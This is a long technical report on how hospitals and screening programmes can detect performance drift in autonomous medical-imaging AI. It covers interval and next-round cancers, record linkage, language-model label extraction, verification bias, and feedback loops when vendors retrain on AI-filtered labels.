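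Counting only the cancers that appear in the first year after a screen shortens the wait by a year or two. These cancers are also more likely than later ones to have been missed at screening. In a Dutch review that Houssami and Hunter describe, reviewers judged that readers had missed 31.3% of the interval cancers from the first year and 19.1% of those from the second. In Moshina and colleagues' study, 17 of the 19 cancers with nothing visible at screening appeared in the second year.

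The first-year count can give as strong a signal as the three-year count, even though it is smaller. Older figures for the British programme are 5.5 interval cancers per 10,000 women in the first year and 29.1 over all three, or about 28 and 146 for 50,000 women. If 10 of the 20 extra missed cancers surface in the first year and the other 10 in the next two, the first-year count rises by 1.9 standard deviations and the three-year count by 1.7.

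Whichever count a programme uses, it has to store the AI's score, version and threshold for every exam, and which scanner was used, until the diagnoses arrive. On the Irish timetable, that means keeping the records for at least eight years.

### Other reasons for the rate to change

Interval cancers can become more or less common while the AI stays the same.

*Late invitations* leave more time for cancers to appear before the next screen. If a two-year programme falls six months behind, and cancers appear in those months at the British third-year rate of 12.2 per 10,000 women a year, the programme will record about 6 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. That increase is about a third of MASAI's standard rate. Counting only cancers diagnosed within 24 months of the screen removes the effect of the delay.

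Mammograms outside the programme, known as opportunistic screening, can find a tumour that the next routine screen would otherwise have found. The cancer then counts as an interval cancer, because the definition doesn't depend on how doctors found it. A campaign that encourages women to report symptoms early has the same effect.

*The women* may change. Dense breasts, hormone replacement therapy and a family history of breast cancer all make interval cancers more likely.

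*The equipment* may improve. When one Dutch region replaced film with digital mammography, its interval cancer rate fell from 20 to 17 per 10,000 screens. A programme that buys better machines in the same year it hands exams to an AI could see a steady rate even though the AI misses more cancers.

The cancer registry may become more complete. If it used to record 85% of cases and now records 95%, the measured interval cancer rate rises by about 12%, even if the women screened and the AI have not changed.

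MASAI avoided all of these because it randomly assigned women to the two groups, so any such change affected both alike. A programme in routine use has no such comparison group unless it keeps sending some low-scoring exams to radiologists.

### Counting only the women the AI cleared

A programme can learn more from interval cancers by checking how each woman's exam was read. If the AI flagged the exam and a radiologist called it normal, the cancer provides little evidence about autonomous reading. The AI's record should include only cancers in women whose exams it cleared alone.

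In Hovda and colleagues' data, clearing 70% of exams would put about 31 of the 89 interval cancers per 50,000 women in the cleared group and 58 in the group that radiologists still read. If a fault added 10 interval cancers to the cleared group, the increase would be about one standard deviation of the total count, but nearly two standard deviations of the cleared group's count.

Women whose exams radiologists still read can also serve as a partial control, because late invitations and a better registry affect both groups. If interval cancers rise by a third among women the AI cleared but not among the others, the AI is the more likely cause. This comparison is noisier than one against a fixed baseline because both counts vary by chance, and the 10 extra cases would shift the ratio by only about 1.3 standard deviations. It also can't correct for changes that affect the groups differently,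 such as a new AI version that sends more women with dense breasts to the radiologists.

Sorting the cleared cases by whether the cancer was clearly visible helps even more. Of Moshina and colleagues' 46 interval cancers, 19 had AI scores of 7 or lower and would have been cleared under the AITIC trial's threshold. Reviewers judged only one of the 19 to be clearly visible. At that rate, a programme of 50,000 women would have about 2 clear misses among its 31 cleared interval cancers. Raising an alarm at 5 clear misses would give a false alarm about 5% of the time. If 5 of a fault's 10 extra cancers are clear misses, this alarm would detect the fault 83% of the time, compared with 29% when counting all interval cancers.

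That calculation relies on one case in 19, so a programme would have to establish its own rate during shadow operation. The calculation also depends on reviewers keeping the same standards. If a new panel starts calling subtle cancers clear misses, the count could reach 5 even if the AI's performance hasn't changed. Mixing some interval cancers from before the handover into each year's review would show whether the standards have changed. Reviewers may also not consider an AI's misses clear. In AITIC, one of the two standard readers had overlooked most of the cancers that the AI missed, and a panel might well classify such cancers as visible in hindsight rather than as clear misses.

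### Cancers found at the next screen

Many missed cancers cause no symptoms before the woman's next mammogram. In Kelly and colleagues' data, screening found cancer in 876 women, 336 had interval cancers, and the next round found cancer in 789 three years later. Google's AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of the next-round cancers on the original mammograms. Counting next-round cancers as misses too raises the AI's miss rate among cleared exams from 30 to about 85 per 10,000.

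Most of these are unlikely to be errors, since a tumour has three years to appear. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, treats both interval and next-round cancers as possible misses that each need careful review. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a Norwegian trial in which five radiologists reread 110 negative mammograms from women who later had an interval or next-round cancer. All five called 53 of the mammograms normal, and they had to discuss the other 57 before deciding whether anyone had missed a cancer.

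Next-round cancers are a practical check because the programme finds them itself and doesn't have to wait for a registry. The radiologist who examines the new mammogram can also open the old one at the same time. These cancers are more numerous than interval cancers, but the programme can find them only in women who come back. In the Australian figures, 77.7% of women who had attended at least three rounds returned within 27 months, compared with 53.9% of those who had attended once.

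Under autonomous reading, the same AI also reads the next mammogram. Suppose it can't recognise a certain type of tumour on images from a new scanner. It clears a woman with such a tumour in 2027 and may clear her again in 2030. If it does, her cancer is missing from the next-round count, and the programme learns of it only when she develops symptoms. Next-round cancers therefore work best for detecting faults that the AI no longer has, for instance because the vendor has replaced the faulty version. To detect a lasting fault, radiologists have to read the new mammograms of some women whom the AI has cleared twice. A programme that already audits cleared exams can draw part of its random sample from these women and have the auditors look at both mammograms.

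## Finding misses in later clinical records

A screening programme can count interval cancers because it invites the same women again and a registry records their cancers. A patient who has a chest X-ray for a cough, or a head scan after a fall, has no scheduled repeat exam. To find out whether the AI wrongly cleared such a patient, the hospital has to search its ordinary records for a later event that contradicts the normal result.

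### Events that can reveal a miss

A new diagnosis is the strongest evidence of a miss, especially if a biopsy confirms it. A repeat exam or CT scan that shows disease can provide evidence sooner, but doctors order CTs for many reasons. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving abnormal chest X-rays to the top of the reading list. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report that 13,347 patients had a CT after their X-ray, but only 2,766 had it within 14 days. The team checked the records and found that the X-ray had not prompted any of the later CTs.

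Return visits and admissions are even less specific. *The clinical efficacy and patient satisfaction of the virtual fracture clinic* reviews clinics that assess injuries remotely. One clinic missed 31 injuries among 3,877 patients, but 262 patients came back for unexplained reasons. A hospital that investigated every return would open about eight charts for each missed injury. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* notes that counts of all return visits predict errors poorly. Pairing a symptom at the first visit with a specific disease at the second, such as dizziness followed by a stroke, works better.

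*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a workflow in which doctors can ask a radiologist to review an X-ray that the AI has reported as normal. Each request would produce a label within days. But doctors will mostly ask when the result surprises them, so requests should reveal a missed pneumonia in a feverish patient more often than a small tumour in someone who feels well.

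According to the same paper, incident reports will probably be insufficient because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. Complaints and legal claims also capture only some errors. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that early studies based on malpractice claims and hospital quality reviews mostly captured the more harmful ones. A hospital should investigate every complaint about a cleared exam, but too few patients complain for the number of complaints to show drift.

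### Building a check

A search for every kind of later illness would produce too many false leads, so a hospital should build one check at a time:

1. Choose a finding that the AI is supposed to flag, such as lung cancer or a hip fracture.
2. Set a time window. Pneumonia can develop within days of a clear X-ray, so its window has to be short. Lung cancer needs many months.
3. Write the linkage rule. It states how to match patients between databases, whom to exclude because they already had the disease, and which exam counts if a patient had several.
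4. Pull the later reports and diagnoses for every AI-cleared patient in the window.
5. Have a radiologist compare the cleared image with the later diagnosis and record whether the disease was visible.

Matching X-rays to later cancer records loses some patients. Bradley, Hatton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms*, compared X-rays from a walk-in service in Leeds with the hospital's database of confirmed lung cancers. They had to discard 342 of the 9,367 X-rays because of errors in the patients' details.

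As with interval cancers, the radiologist should read the early images mixed with some from patients who stayed well, and needs categories for the cause of each apparent miss. *Root Cause Analysis of Patients with Pancreatic Cancer* applied such a review to scans from the 18 months before diagnosis. About 8% of patients had a scan that didn't lead to a diagnosis, and in a third of these cases a visible abnormality had gone unrecognised. Without the review, the other cases would have inflated the error count.

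### Lung cancer after a cleared chest X-ray

Suppose a hospital's AI clears 20,000 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners (GPs) each year. The LungIMPACT trial gives a rough idea of how many of these patients will turn out to have lung cancer. Among its 93,326 X-rays, the AI found nothing abnormal in 55 patients who were later diagnosed with lung cancer. Radiologists or reporting radiographers had reported an abnormality in 22 of these patients and nothing abnormal in the other 33.

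The example rests on four assumptions:

- The AI would have cleared 40% of the trial's X-rays, close to the 42.3% average in the review of autonomous chest X-ray studies. That makes about 15 cancers per 10,000 cleared X-rays, or 30 a year at this hospital.
- All 30 diagnoses arrive within a year. In the trial, follow-up ranged from about five months to nearly two years.
- A human reader would have reported an abnormality in 12 of the 30 and nothing in the other 18, the same proportions as in the trial.
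- Linking the records and rereading the images takes three months.

If a fault doubles the first group from 12 to 24, the total rises from 30 to 42. An alarm at 40 cancers would detect the fault 64% of the time and give a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the radiologist who rereads the images can pick out the cancers that a human would have reported, the hospital can count only those. An alarm at 19 would then detect the fault 87% of the time and give a false alarm about 4% of the time.

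The result arrives 27 months after the fault begins: a year to collect the X-rays, a year for the last patient's window to close, and three months for the checking. By then the AI has cleared 45,000 X-rays. A shorter window barely helps. In Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues' *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* (2021), 376 of 2,129 patients with lung cancer had a negative result on their first GP-ordered X-ray in the year before diagnosis. Half of them waited more than 204 days for the diagnosis, and a quarter waited less than 105. With the same delays, the hypothetical hospital would see:

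| Window after the X-ray | Cancers found among a year's cleared X-rays | Time from start of fault to result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 8 | 18 months |
| 29 weeks | 15 | 22 months |
| 41 weeks | 22 | 24 months |
| One year | 30 | 27 months |

The expected count depends heavily on the patients and the AI. In the walk-in service, where everyone was over 50 and had symptoms, 28 of 8,043 negative X-rays were followed by a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. At that rate, the hypothetical hospital would expect 70 cancers instead of 30. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that sensitivity for visible tumours ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% across seven commercial products tested on the same 5,235 X-rays. The hospital should therefore take its expected count from its own shadow operation.

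### How many missed cancers each signal catches

The two Leeds studies and LungIMPACT also show how many lung cancers would have come to light through different signals after a negative X-ray.

| Signal | Cancers it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis within six weeks | 26 of 376 (7%) |
| Second GP-ordered X-ray, with a result that called for more tests | 68 of 376 (18%) |
| CT within 32 days | About a quarter of the 33 that both the AI and the human reader called normal |
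| Diagnosis within one year | 28 of the 57 found within two years (49%) |

A repeat X-ray is a weak signal because only 98 of the 376 patients had one ordered by a GP, and in 30 of those 98 it was negative again. These figures are only an approximate guide to AI-cleared exams, because "negative" in the Leeds studies included X-rays with an abnormality that the radiologist thought needed no follow-up, and an AI would flag some of those. But the 146 patients whose first X-ray was reported as entirely normal waited about as long as the rest, a median of 193 days.

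### Extracting diagnoses from reports with language models

For lung cancer, the hospital can use its list of confirmed cases. Few hospitals keep such a list for brain bleeds or pneumonia, so most have to extract the diagnosis from the free text of later reports. A large language model can do this quickly, but it can't label the cleared exam itself, because no radiologist wrote a report on it.

AuntMinnie's *CMIMI* (2024) describes an early test at Emory University in Atlanta. Researchers used the open model Llama 3 8B to label reports from 8,966 CT scans for lung clots and 14,637 head scans, then compared the labels with the results of two commercial AIs that Emory had installed in 2023. The clot AI's sensitivity was 80.3%, compared with 93% in its FDA documents, and the bleed AI's was 92.2%, compared with 93.6%. Both were less sensitive on outpatients, at 77% and 87.4%.

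The fall for clots may be partly an artefact of the labels. If the language model wrongly labels a healthy scan as diseased, the AI appears to have missed something. For an AI that makes no mistakes at all, the measured sensitivity is

$$\text{measured sensitivity} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-s)},$$

where *p* is the share of exams with disease and *s* is the specificity of the labels. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, also from Emory, simulated this effect. With disease in 10% of exams and a label specificity of 90%, a perfect AI appeared to have a sensitivity of only about 53%. At LungIMPACT's lung cancer rate of 0.6%, the formula gives 38% even if label specificity is 99%. In the clot study, if 10% of scans had shown a clot, wrong labels on about 2% of the clot-free scans would have been enough to make an AI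 with 93% sensitivity appear to have 80%.

Language models also do much better on some reports than on others. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, describe a study by Rohren and colleagues in which GPT-4 made one error on 200 head scan reports, all drawn at random from scans that an AI had flagged. Flanders and colleagues ran nine language models on 29,766 head scan reports from 14 hospitals and checked 1,726 by hand, mostly cases where the models' majority label contradicted the bleed-detection AI. The best models had an AUC of only 0.78. The highest-scoring open model, Llama 3.3 70B, correctly classified 85% of the reports that described a bleed and 72% of those that didn't.

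Finding misses depends on these reports, so the lower figures are a useful warning, although they would understate accuracy on ordinary reports. Some errors came from the prompt, which defined the location only as "intracranial", and the models often counted scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. But they would not help with the 236 of 1,726 reports (14%) that the reviewers found too vague or incomplete to classify, for example because the reports said only that nothing had changed since an earlier scan.

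The choice of language model also affected the bleed AI's measured performance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, the AI's agreement with the labels was 0.52 when GPT-4o alone produced them and 0.57 when all nine models voted. A hospital that changes its language model partway through monitoring could therefore mistake the resulting change in agreement for drift in the imaging AI.

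It is safer to have a radiologist read the reports the language model flags than to count every flag as a cancer. About 15% of the LungIMPACT patients had a later CT, so the hypothetical hospital would have about 3,000 CT reports for its 20,000 cleared patients. If the model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, it flags 88 reports, including 28 or 29 of the 30 cancers. A radiologist can check 88 reports in an afternoon. Without that check, the hospital would record nearly three times the true number of cancers. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes adding a filter before the radiologist's check, to drop cases where the patient's earlier symptoms couldn't plausibly be related to the later disease.

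### Why misses among cleared patients surface less often

Patients whose exams are flagged get more tests, so doctors confirm any disease they have. Patients the AI clears often get no further tests. This verification bias makes an AI look more sensitive than it is. Suppose 120 patients have a disease and the AI flags 90 of them. If doctors test all the flagged patients but only 30% of the cleared ones, the records show 9 of the 30 misses. The AI's sensitivity then appears to be 90 out of 99, or 91%, when it is really 75%. If doctors come to trust the AI and test only 15% of cleared patients, its apparent sensitivity rises to 95%. A falling count of misses may therefore only mean that doctors are testing fewer cleared patients.

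Doctors test the patients who seem most ill rather than a random sample, so dividing the 9 misses by 0.3 doesn't give the true number. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* finds that more elaborate corrections also fail when there are few false negatives. It suggests giving the definitive test to a random sample of people with negative results, though this exposes healthy people to unnecessary procedures. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI screening for tuberculosis, concludes that programmes can't show that a negative result is safe if they rarely test people the AI marks as negative.

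Patients who do get tested may still get the wrong label. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes a study in which a single routine sputum test detected only 7 of 23 tuberculosis cases among people who lived with a patient, so some of the AI's apparent false alarms were correct.

Other biases affect the count in different directions:

- Disease can begin after the exam, as with true interval cancers, particularly if the window for lung cancer is two years.
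- Patients move away or go to another hospital. If a fifth always do, the hospital sees 24 of its 30 cancers every year and can still detect a change. But if the local lung clinic closes, the count falls for no reason connected with the AI.
- Radiologists produce some of the signals themselves. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* counted 58 patients whom a hospital called back after night-time X-rays for injuries, out of 28,655. In 15 of these cases, a radiologist's review had led an orthopaedic doctor to reassess a fracture. If nobody reviews the images, those callbacks stop, and the hospital's record appears to improve.

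A mistaken normal report can also delay the diagnosis that would reveal the mistake. In LungIMPACT, the median time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis was 38 days when both the AI and the human reader found an abnormality, 50 days when only the human did, and 177 days when neither did. Tumour size probably explains part of the difference, since the tumours that neither noticed may have been smaller. But under autonomous reading, the patients in the 50-day group would also receive a normal report, and some of them would wait longer for a diagnosis. A check for cancers diagnosed within three months of the X-ray would have caught most of these cases before handover but would miss many of them afterwards, so it could show fewer misses even as the AI caused more.

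### Misses that leave almost no trace

Some missed findings heal or never cause trouble. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* lists 11 brain bleeds that an AI missed after head injuries. Ten were in the mildest category. The patient with the other bleed, aged 83, spent four days under observation and went home without treatment. Two of the 11 patients died in hospital, one of a stroke caused by a blocked artery and the other of COVID-19 complications. A search for deaths would have found both patients, although neither died of the missed bleed.

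Such misses matter less to patients than a missed cancer, but they may be the first sign that the AI is getting worse at detecting bleeds. A hospital that waits for a patient to return with a serious bleed may learn of the problem only after someone has been harmed.

Searches of later records can't reveal the total number of errors either. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* reports that its automatic searches found missed opportunities for diagnosis but could not give the overall error rate. To estimate what share of misses the records reveal, a hospital first has to find the misses another way. For example, in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, researchers ran an AI on old head scans that radiologists had reported as free of bleeding, and a neuroradiologist confirmed which ones contained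 a missed bleed. The team then searched those patients' medical records for harm.

A hospital could do the same with chest X-rays from before the handover, since patients wrongly reported as normal then were in much the same position as patients the AI wrongly clears now. If later records revealed 10 of 50 such misses, each miss the hospital now finds in its records would probably represent about five in total. The estimate would be too low for types of disease that both the original radiologist and the second AI tend to overlook.

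## Retraining on data the AI has already filtered

When a later diagnosis exposes a miss, the hospital can correct that patient's record, but if no one discovers the miss, the record keeps the AI's result of "normal". That can harm future patients too, because vendors may train and test new versions of their software on hospital records.

### How the loop works

1. The AI clears an exam that shows disease.
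2. The hospital's database stores the exam as normal.
3. The vendor collects recent exams and their recorded results to train a new version.
4. Training lowers the new version's scores for exams that look like the missed one.
5. The new version clears such exams even more confidently, and the database collects more of them.

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 exams, of which 100 show disease. The AI flags 80 of these, and radiologists confirm them. The other 20 are a faint type that the AI always clears. The AI's true sensitivity is 80%, but it comes out as 100% when measured against the hospital's records, which count only the 80 confirmed cases as disease.

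Some healthy exams will look like the faint type. If there are 60 of them, disease is present in 20 of the 80 exams with that appearance, or 25%. Before handover, radiologists might have recognised half of the 20 cases, so the records would have listed disease in 10 of the 80 exams. After handover the records list it in none of them, and a network trained on those records will learn to score the whole group close to zero. Lowering the old version's threshold could have caught some of these patients, but even a much lower threshold may miss them with the new version.

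The same records can also make a better version look worse. If the vendor builds a version that flags 15 of the 20 faint cases, a test against the records counts all 15 as false alarms. Both versions appear to have 100% sensitivity, and the better one appears to have lower specificity.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found signs of this effect when 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The students worked with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. Measured against those labels, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. An independent panel then regraded the X-rays and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that chance could explain. The panel found arthritis in 5 of the 25 knees labelled healthy in the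 collection, and graded none of the 25 labelled arthritic as healthy. The panel members often disagreed, though, so they may have graded more strictly.

### Experiments on error amplification

When a model's errors corrupt the labels, retraining on those labels reinforces the errors, a process researchers call error amplification. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with records from about 31,000 intensive care stays, using models that predicted which patients would die. It assumed that doctors would give only palliative care to a patient wrongly predicted to die, and that the patient would then die, making the prediction look correct.

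With accurate labels, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on 1996–97 data and never updated, but with the feedback loop in place, the model that was never updated did better. In another test, the AUC stayed stable through repeated updates while the false positive rate kept rising, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have missed the increase.

In autonomous reading, missed cases corrupt the labels, rather than false alarms. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) state in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that their results apply equally to missed cases. They also point out that a silent trial, their term for shadow operation, can't reveal the feedback loop because the model's output doesn't yet affect the labels.

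In the 2022 paper, frequent updates did much more damage when the team kept only recent training data than when it kept everything. For example, suppose a vendor starts with 50,000 exams from before handover, including 100 faint cases that radiologists labelled correctly. Each year it adds 10,000 exams, including 20 faint cases wrongly labelled normal.

| Years after handover | Share of faint cases labelled normal if the vendor keeps all exams | Share if it keeps only the newest 50,000 |
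|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 38% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% |

The damage in the simulation was probably larger than it would be in a screening programme. A false positive rate of 20% among the nine in ten patients who survived would corrupt about 18% of all labels. In the 10,000-exam example, the AI corrupts only 0.2% of the labels, but these include a fifth of all the disease. Overall accuracy would barely change as the AI stopped detecting one type of case.

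*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found a similar pattern with everyday photographs. Its classifiers labelled part of their own future training data over 90 rounds, while the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000. Overall accuracy rose by 2.4% when the model had labelled half of the new images, and by 1.6% when it had labelled 80%. In both cases, the model's tendency to label too many images "dog" also grew.

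The worst case is an AI that learns only from its own output. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to write reports for 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained four more versions in turn, each on the previous version's reports. Among patients with a serious abnormality, the share whose report found nothing acute rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The paper's results for collapsed lung conflict. Detection fell from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the last version reported the condition in 95% of all images. The direction of the overall result is therefore more reliable than its size.

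In a related test, a text-only model trained without any human-written reports had a 39-fold rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real reports. When a quarter of the training data came from humans, perplexity rose only about 1.5-fold. The test didn't measure missed disease.

There is little evidence from live use. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which warns a Toronto hospital when a patient is likely to deteriorate. They estimated that contaminated outcomes would reduce AUC by less than 2% per retraining, but that the losses would add up. However, CHARTwatch's labels go wrong for a different reason than a diagnostic AI's. If a warning leads doctors to save a patient, the record makes the correct warning look like a false alarm, a problem described in *Feedback loops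 in intensive care unit prognostic models*. A diagnostic AI rarely has this problem, because finding a tumour doesn't remove it from the record.

### Training only on exams that radiologists read

A vendor could avoid the false "normal" labels by discarding every exam that the AI cleared. In the intensive care simulations, the equivalent step (dropping every patient the model predicted would die) worked best of the practical remedies, but in imaging this approach creates new problems.

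Suppose the AI in the example flags 4,000 of the 10,000 exams. Disease is present in 2% of those 4,000, compared with 1% of all exams, so a model trained on them will overestimate risk. The 5,980 healthy exams that the AI cleared are missing, so the remaining healthy exams are unusually hard to tell from diseased ones. The remaining diseased exams are unusually easy to detect because all 20 faint cases are missing too.

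Testing a new version only on exams the current AI flagged is also misleading. The current AI's sensitivity on those exams is 100% and its specificity is zero, so a new version can't appear to find more disease, however good it is.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the standard example, bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have come back for trial, so a model trained on released defendants may not work for those kept in jail.

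The usual correction is weighting, as in the audits of cleared exams. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail even when researchers know everything that influenced the selection. Autonomous reading is a clear example. The hospital knows that an exam has no human label because its score was below the threshold, but no exam below the threshold had any chance of being read, so there are no labels to weight.

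A model trained on selected patients can rank other patients backwards. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from a heart tracing (ECG) which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. Only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test had labels. The models' AUC was 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Among untested patients, their AUC for predicting serious heart problems within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. Some drop was expected because the two outcomes differ, but that difference alone doesn't explain a reversed ranking.

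Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by how doctors choose patients for the test. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG, and doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for the test only if something else worries them, such as severe chest pain. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with a high risk of disease.

The same could happen if doctors can ask a radiologist to review AI-cleared X-rays. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cleared patients have a lung clot, which usually doesn't show on a chest X-ray. Doctors request a review and further tests for half of the patients with a clot and 2% of the others. The reviewed group contains 50 patients with a clot and 198 without, so about 20% of these normal-looking X-rays have a disease label. If a vendor added them to its training data without allowing for how doctors chose them, the AI could learn to give clear lungs a high score.

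Radiologists may also label exams differently when they read only flagged ones, because disease is more common in those exams. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in a field experiment that the share of positive cases people see biases their labels, and that the bias carries over to networks trained on those labels.

### When the baseline moves

If a hospital keeps recalculating its baseline from recent data, slow drift becomes part of the baseline.

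For example, suppose an AI clears 60% of 4,000 exams a month, and that share rises by 0.3 percentage points every month. If the hospital compares each month with the month before, an alarm limit of three standard errors is 3.3 points, and the chart will probably give no alarm in two years. By then the AI clears 67% of exams. If the hospital always compares with the original 60%, the limit is 2.3 points, and the increase exceeds it in about eight months.

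Recalculating the baseline for accuracy is riskier still. In the 10,000-exam example, radiologists recognised 10 of the 20 faint cases before handover, so the AI's recorded sensitivity was 80 of 90, or 89%. After handover, none of the AI's misses are recorded, so the figure rises to 100%. Adam and colleagues suggest using such a jump as a test for a feedback loop. A hospital that mistook it for an improvement and made 100% its new baseline would hide the 20 misses.

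New versions of the AI can drift in the same way. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a retrained model may replace the old one. In an engineered test on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a new version's sensitivity fell to 0.702, which was above the fixed minimum of 0.66 but 0.021 below the original model's 0.723. Because the system allowed a drop of only 0.015 from the original, it sent the new version to clinicians for review.

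If the system had compared each version only with its predecessor, updates that each lost 0.010 in sensitivity would all have passed that check. After five updates, sensitivity would be 0.673, still above the minimum. Comparing each version with the original model would stop the second update.

A frozen baseline keeps triggering alarms after harmless changes, such as a new scanner with its own properly tested threshold. The hospital then needs an additional baseline for that scanner. It should keep the old baseline and adopt the new one only after measuring the AI's accuracy with labels that don't come from the AI.

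### Breaking the loop

*Random human reading.* If radiologists read a random sample of cleared exams, every kind of exam has some chance of getting a human label, which makes weighting possible again. A hospital's audit sample can serve this purpose, but it yields few training cases. Sampling 5% of the 6,000 cleared exams would add 300 readings and include, on average, one of the 20 faint cases. Collecting 100 such cases would take a million exams and 30,000 extra readings, even if radiologists recognised every case.

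*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that temporarily stopping an intervention allows an unbiased evaluation. In a hospital, radiologists would go back to reading every exam for a while. Over 10,000 exams, this pause would require 6,000 extra readings and give radiologists a chance to find all 20 faint cases. It would provide no information about drift that begins after it ends.

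Labels from biopsies and follow-up don't depend on anyone's reading of the original image. But a vendor that waits two years for them before training on an exam the AI cleared will have no training images from the newest scanners, which are often the reason for retraining. Until follow-up is complete, the exam's label should be "unknown" rather than "normal".

The hospital can record where each label came from by adding one field to each exam's record when it stores the result. Adding the field to old records is much harder, because staff may no longer be able to tell who read each exam.

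| Origin of the label | Main weakness | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Exists only for patients whom doctors chose to test | Disease labels for training and testing |
| No diagnosis after a set follow-up period | Slow, and wrong for patients diagnosed elsewhere | Healthy labels for training and testing |
| Radiologist who had not seen the AI's result | Misses subtle disease | Training, and testing if nothing better exists |
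| Radiologist who had seen the AI's result | May lean towards the AI | Training, with caution |
| AI alone | Repeats the AI's own errors | None |

Adam et al. suggest taking a random sample of patients and recording clinicians' opinions before they see the AI's prediction. He et al. want a permanent tag on all AI-written text in medical records.

The tag also matters when monitoring relies on labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes one such method, by Coombs and colleagues. If the imaging AI wrote the report, the label will always agree with the AI's result, so measured accuracy would rise with the share of autonomous reports even if the AI had not improved.

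Software is unlikely to find the bad labels afterwards. In the 2022 simulations, three automatic methods for finding labels corrupted by a feedback loop did no better than chance on credit data.

### How vendors update their products

Most imaging AI doesn't learn from the exams it processes in a hospital. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* reports that most FDA-cleared radiology products are locked, meaning that their parameters stay fixed until the developer retrains, validates and reinstalls them. Filtered data can therefore change these products only when the developer releases a version trained on it, so there is time to check the labels first.

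Retraining may become more frequent. Regulators increasingly let vendors make some updates under a plan approved in advance, and *Predetermined Change Control Plans* lists the usual triggers for retraining as a certain amount of new data, detected drift, a drop in performance, or a fixed schedule, which can be weekly or monthly. Exams from the past month don't yet have a year of follow-up, so an autonomous product retrained monthly would have to rely on older exams, human readings or its own output.

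*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update, made under such a plan, to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original sensitivity and specificity targets on a locked test set. The developers excluded training patients from the test set and compared subgroup results with those of the previous version. These checks are sensible, but for an autonomous product they would detect a feedback loop only if the test labels came from outside that loop.

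It is much less clear how vendors of autonomous products label exams that their own software has cleared. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI that continues to learn in use to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. According to the article's annotated text, this will apply from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. As worded, the rule may not cover a locked product that its vendor retrains between versions, so before installing an update, a hospital should ask where the training and test labels came from.

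## Responding to a drift alarm

An alarm shows that something about the exams or the AI's output has changed. The hospital still has to find out what changed, and decide who reads new exams in the meantime and whether to re-read exams the AI has already cleared. These decisions are urgent because the AI keeps issuing final results while staff investigate.

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the sequence with a weekly graph of how far an AI's predictions for one scanner have moved from those at deployment. A software update came in week 6, and the measure crossed its limit in week 7. In week 8, staff looked for the cause, carried out a limited rollback and paused the AI while they fixed errors in the step that prepares images for it. They retested the AI and switched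 it back on, and the measure was normal again in week 10. The caption identifies no hospital or product, so the graph is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how long a repair takes.

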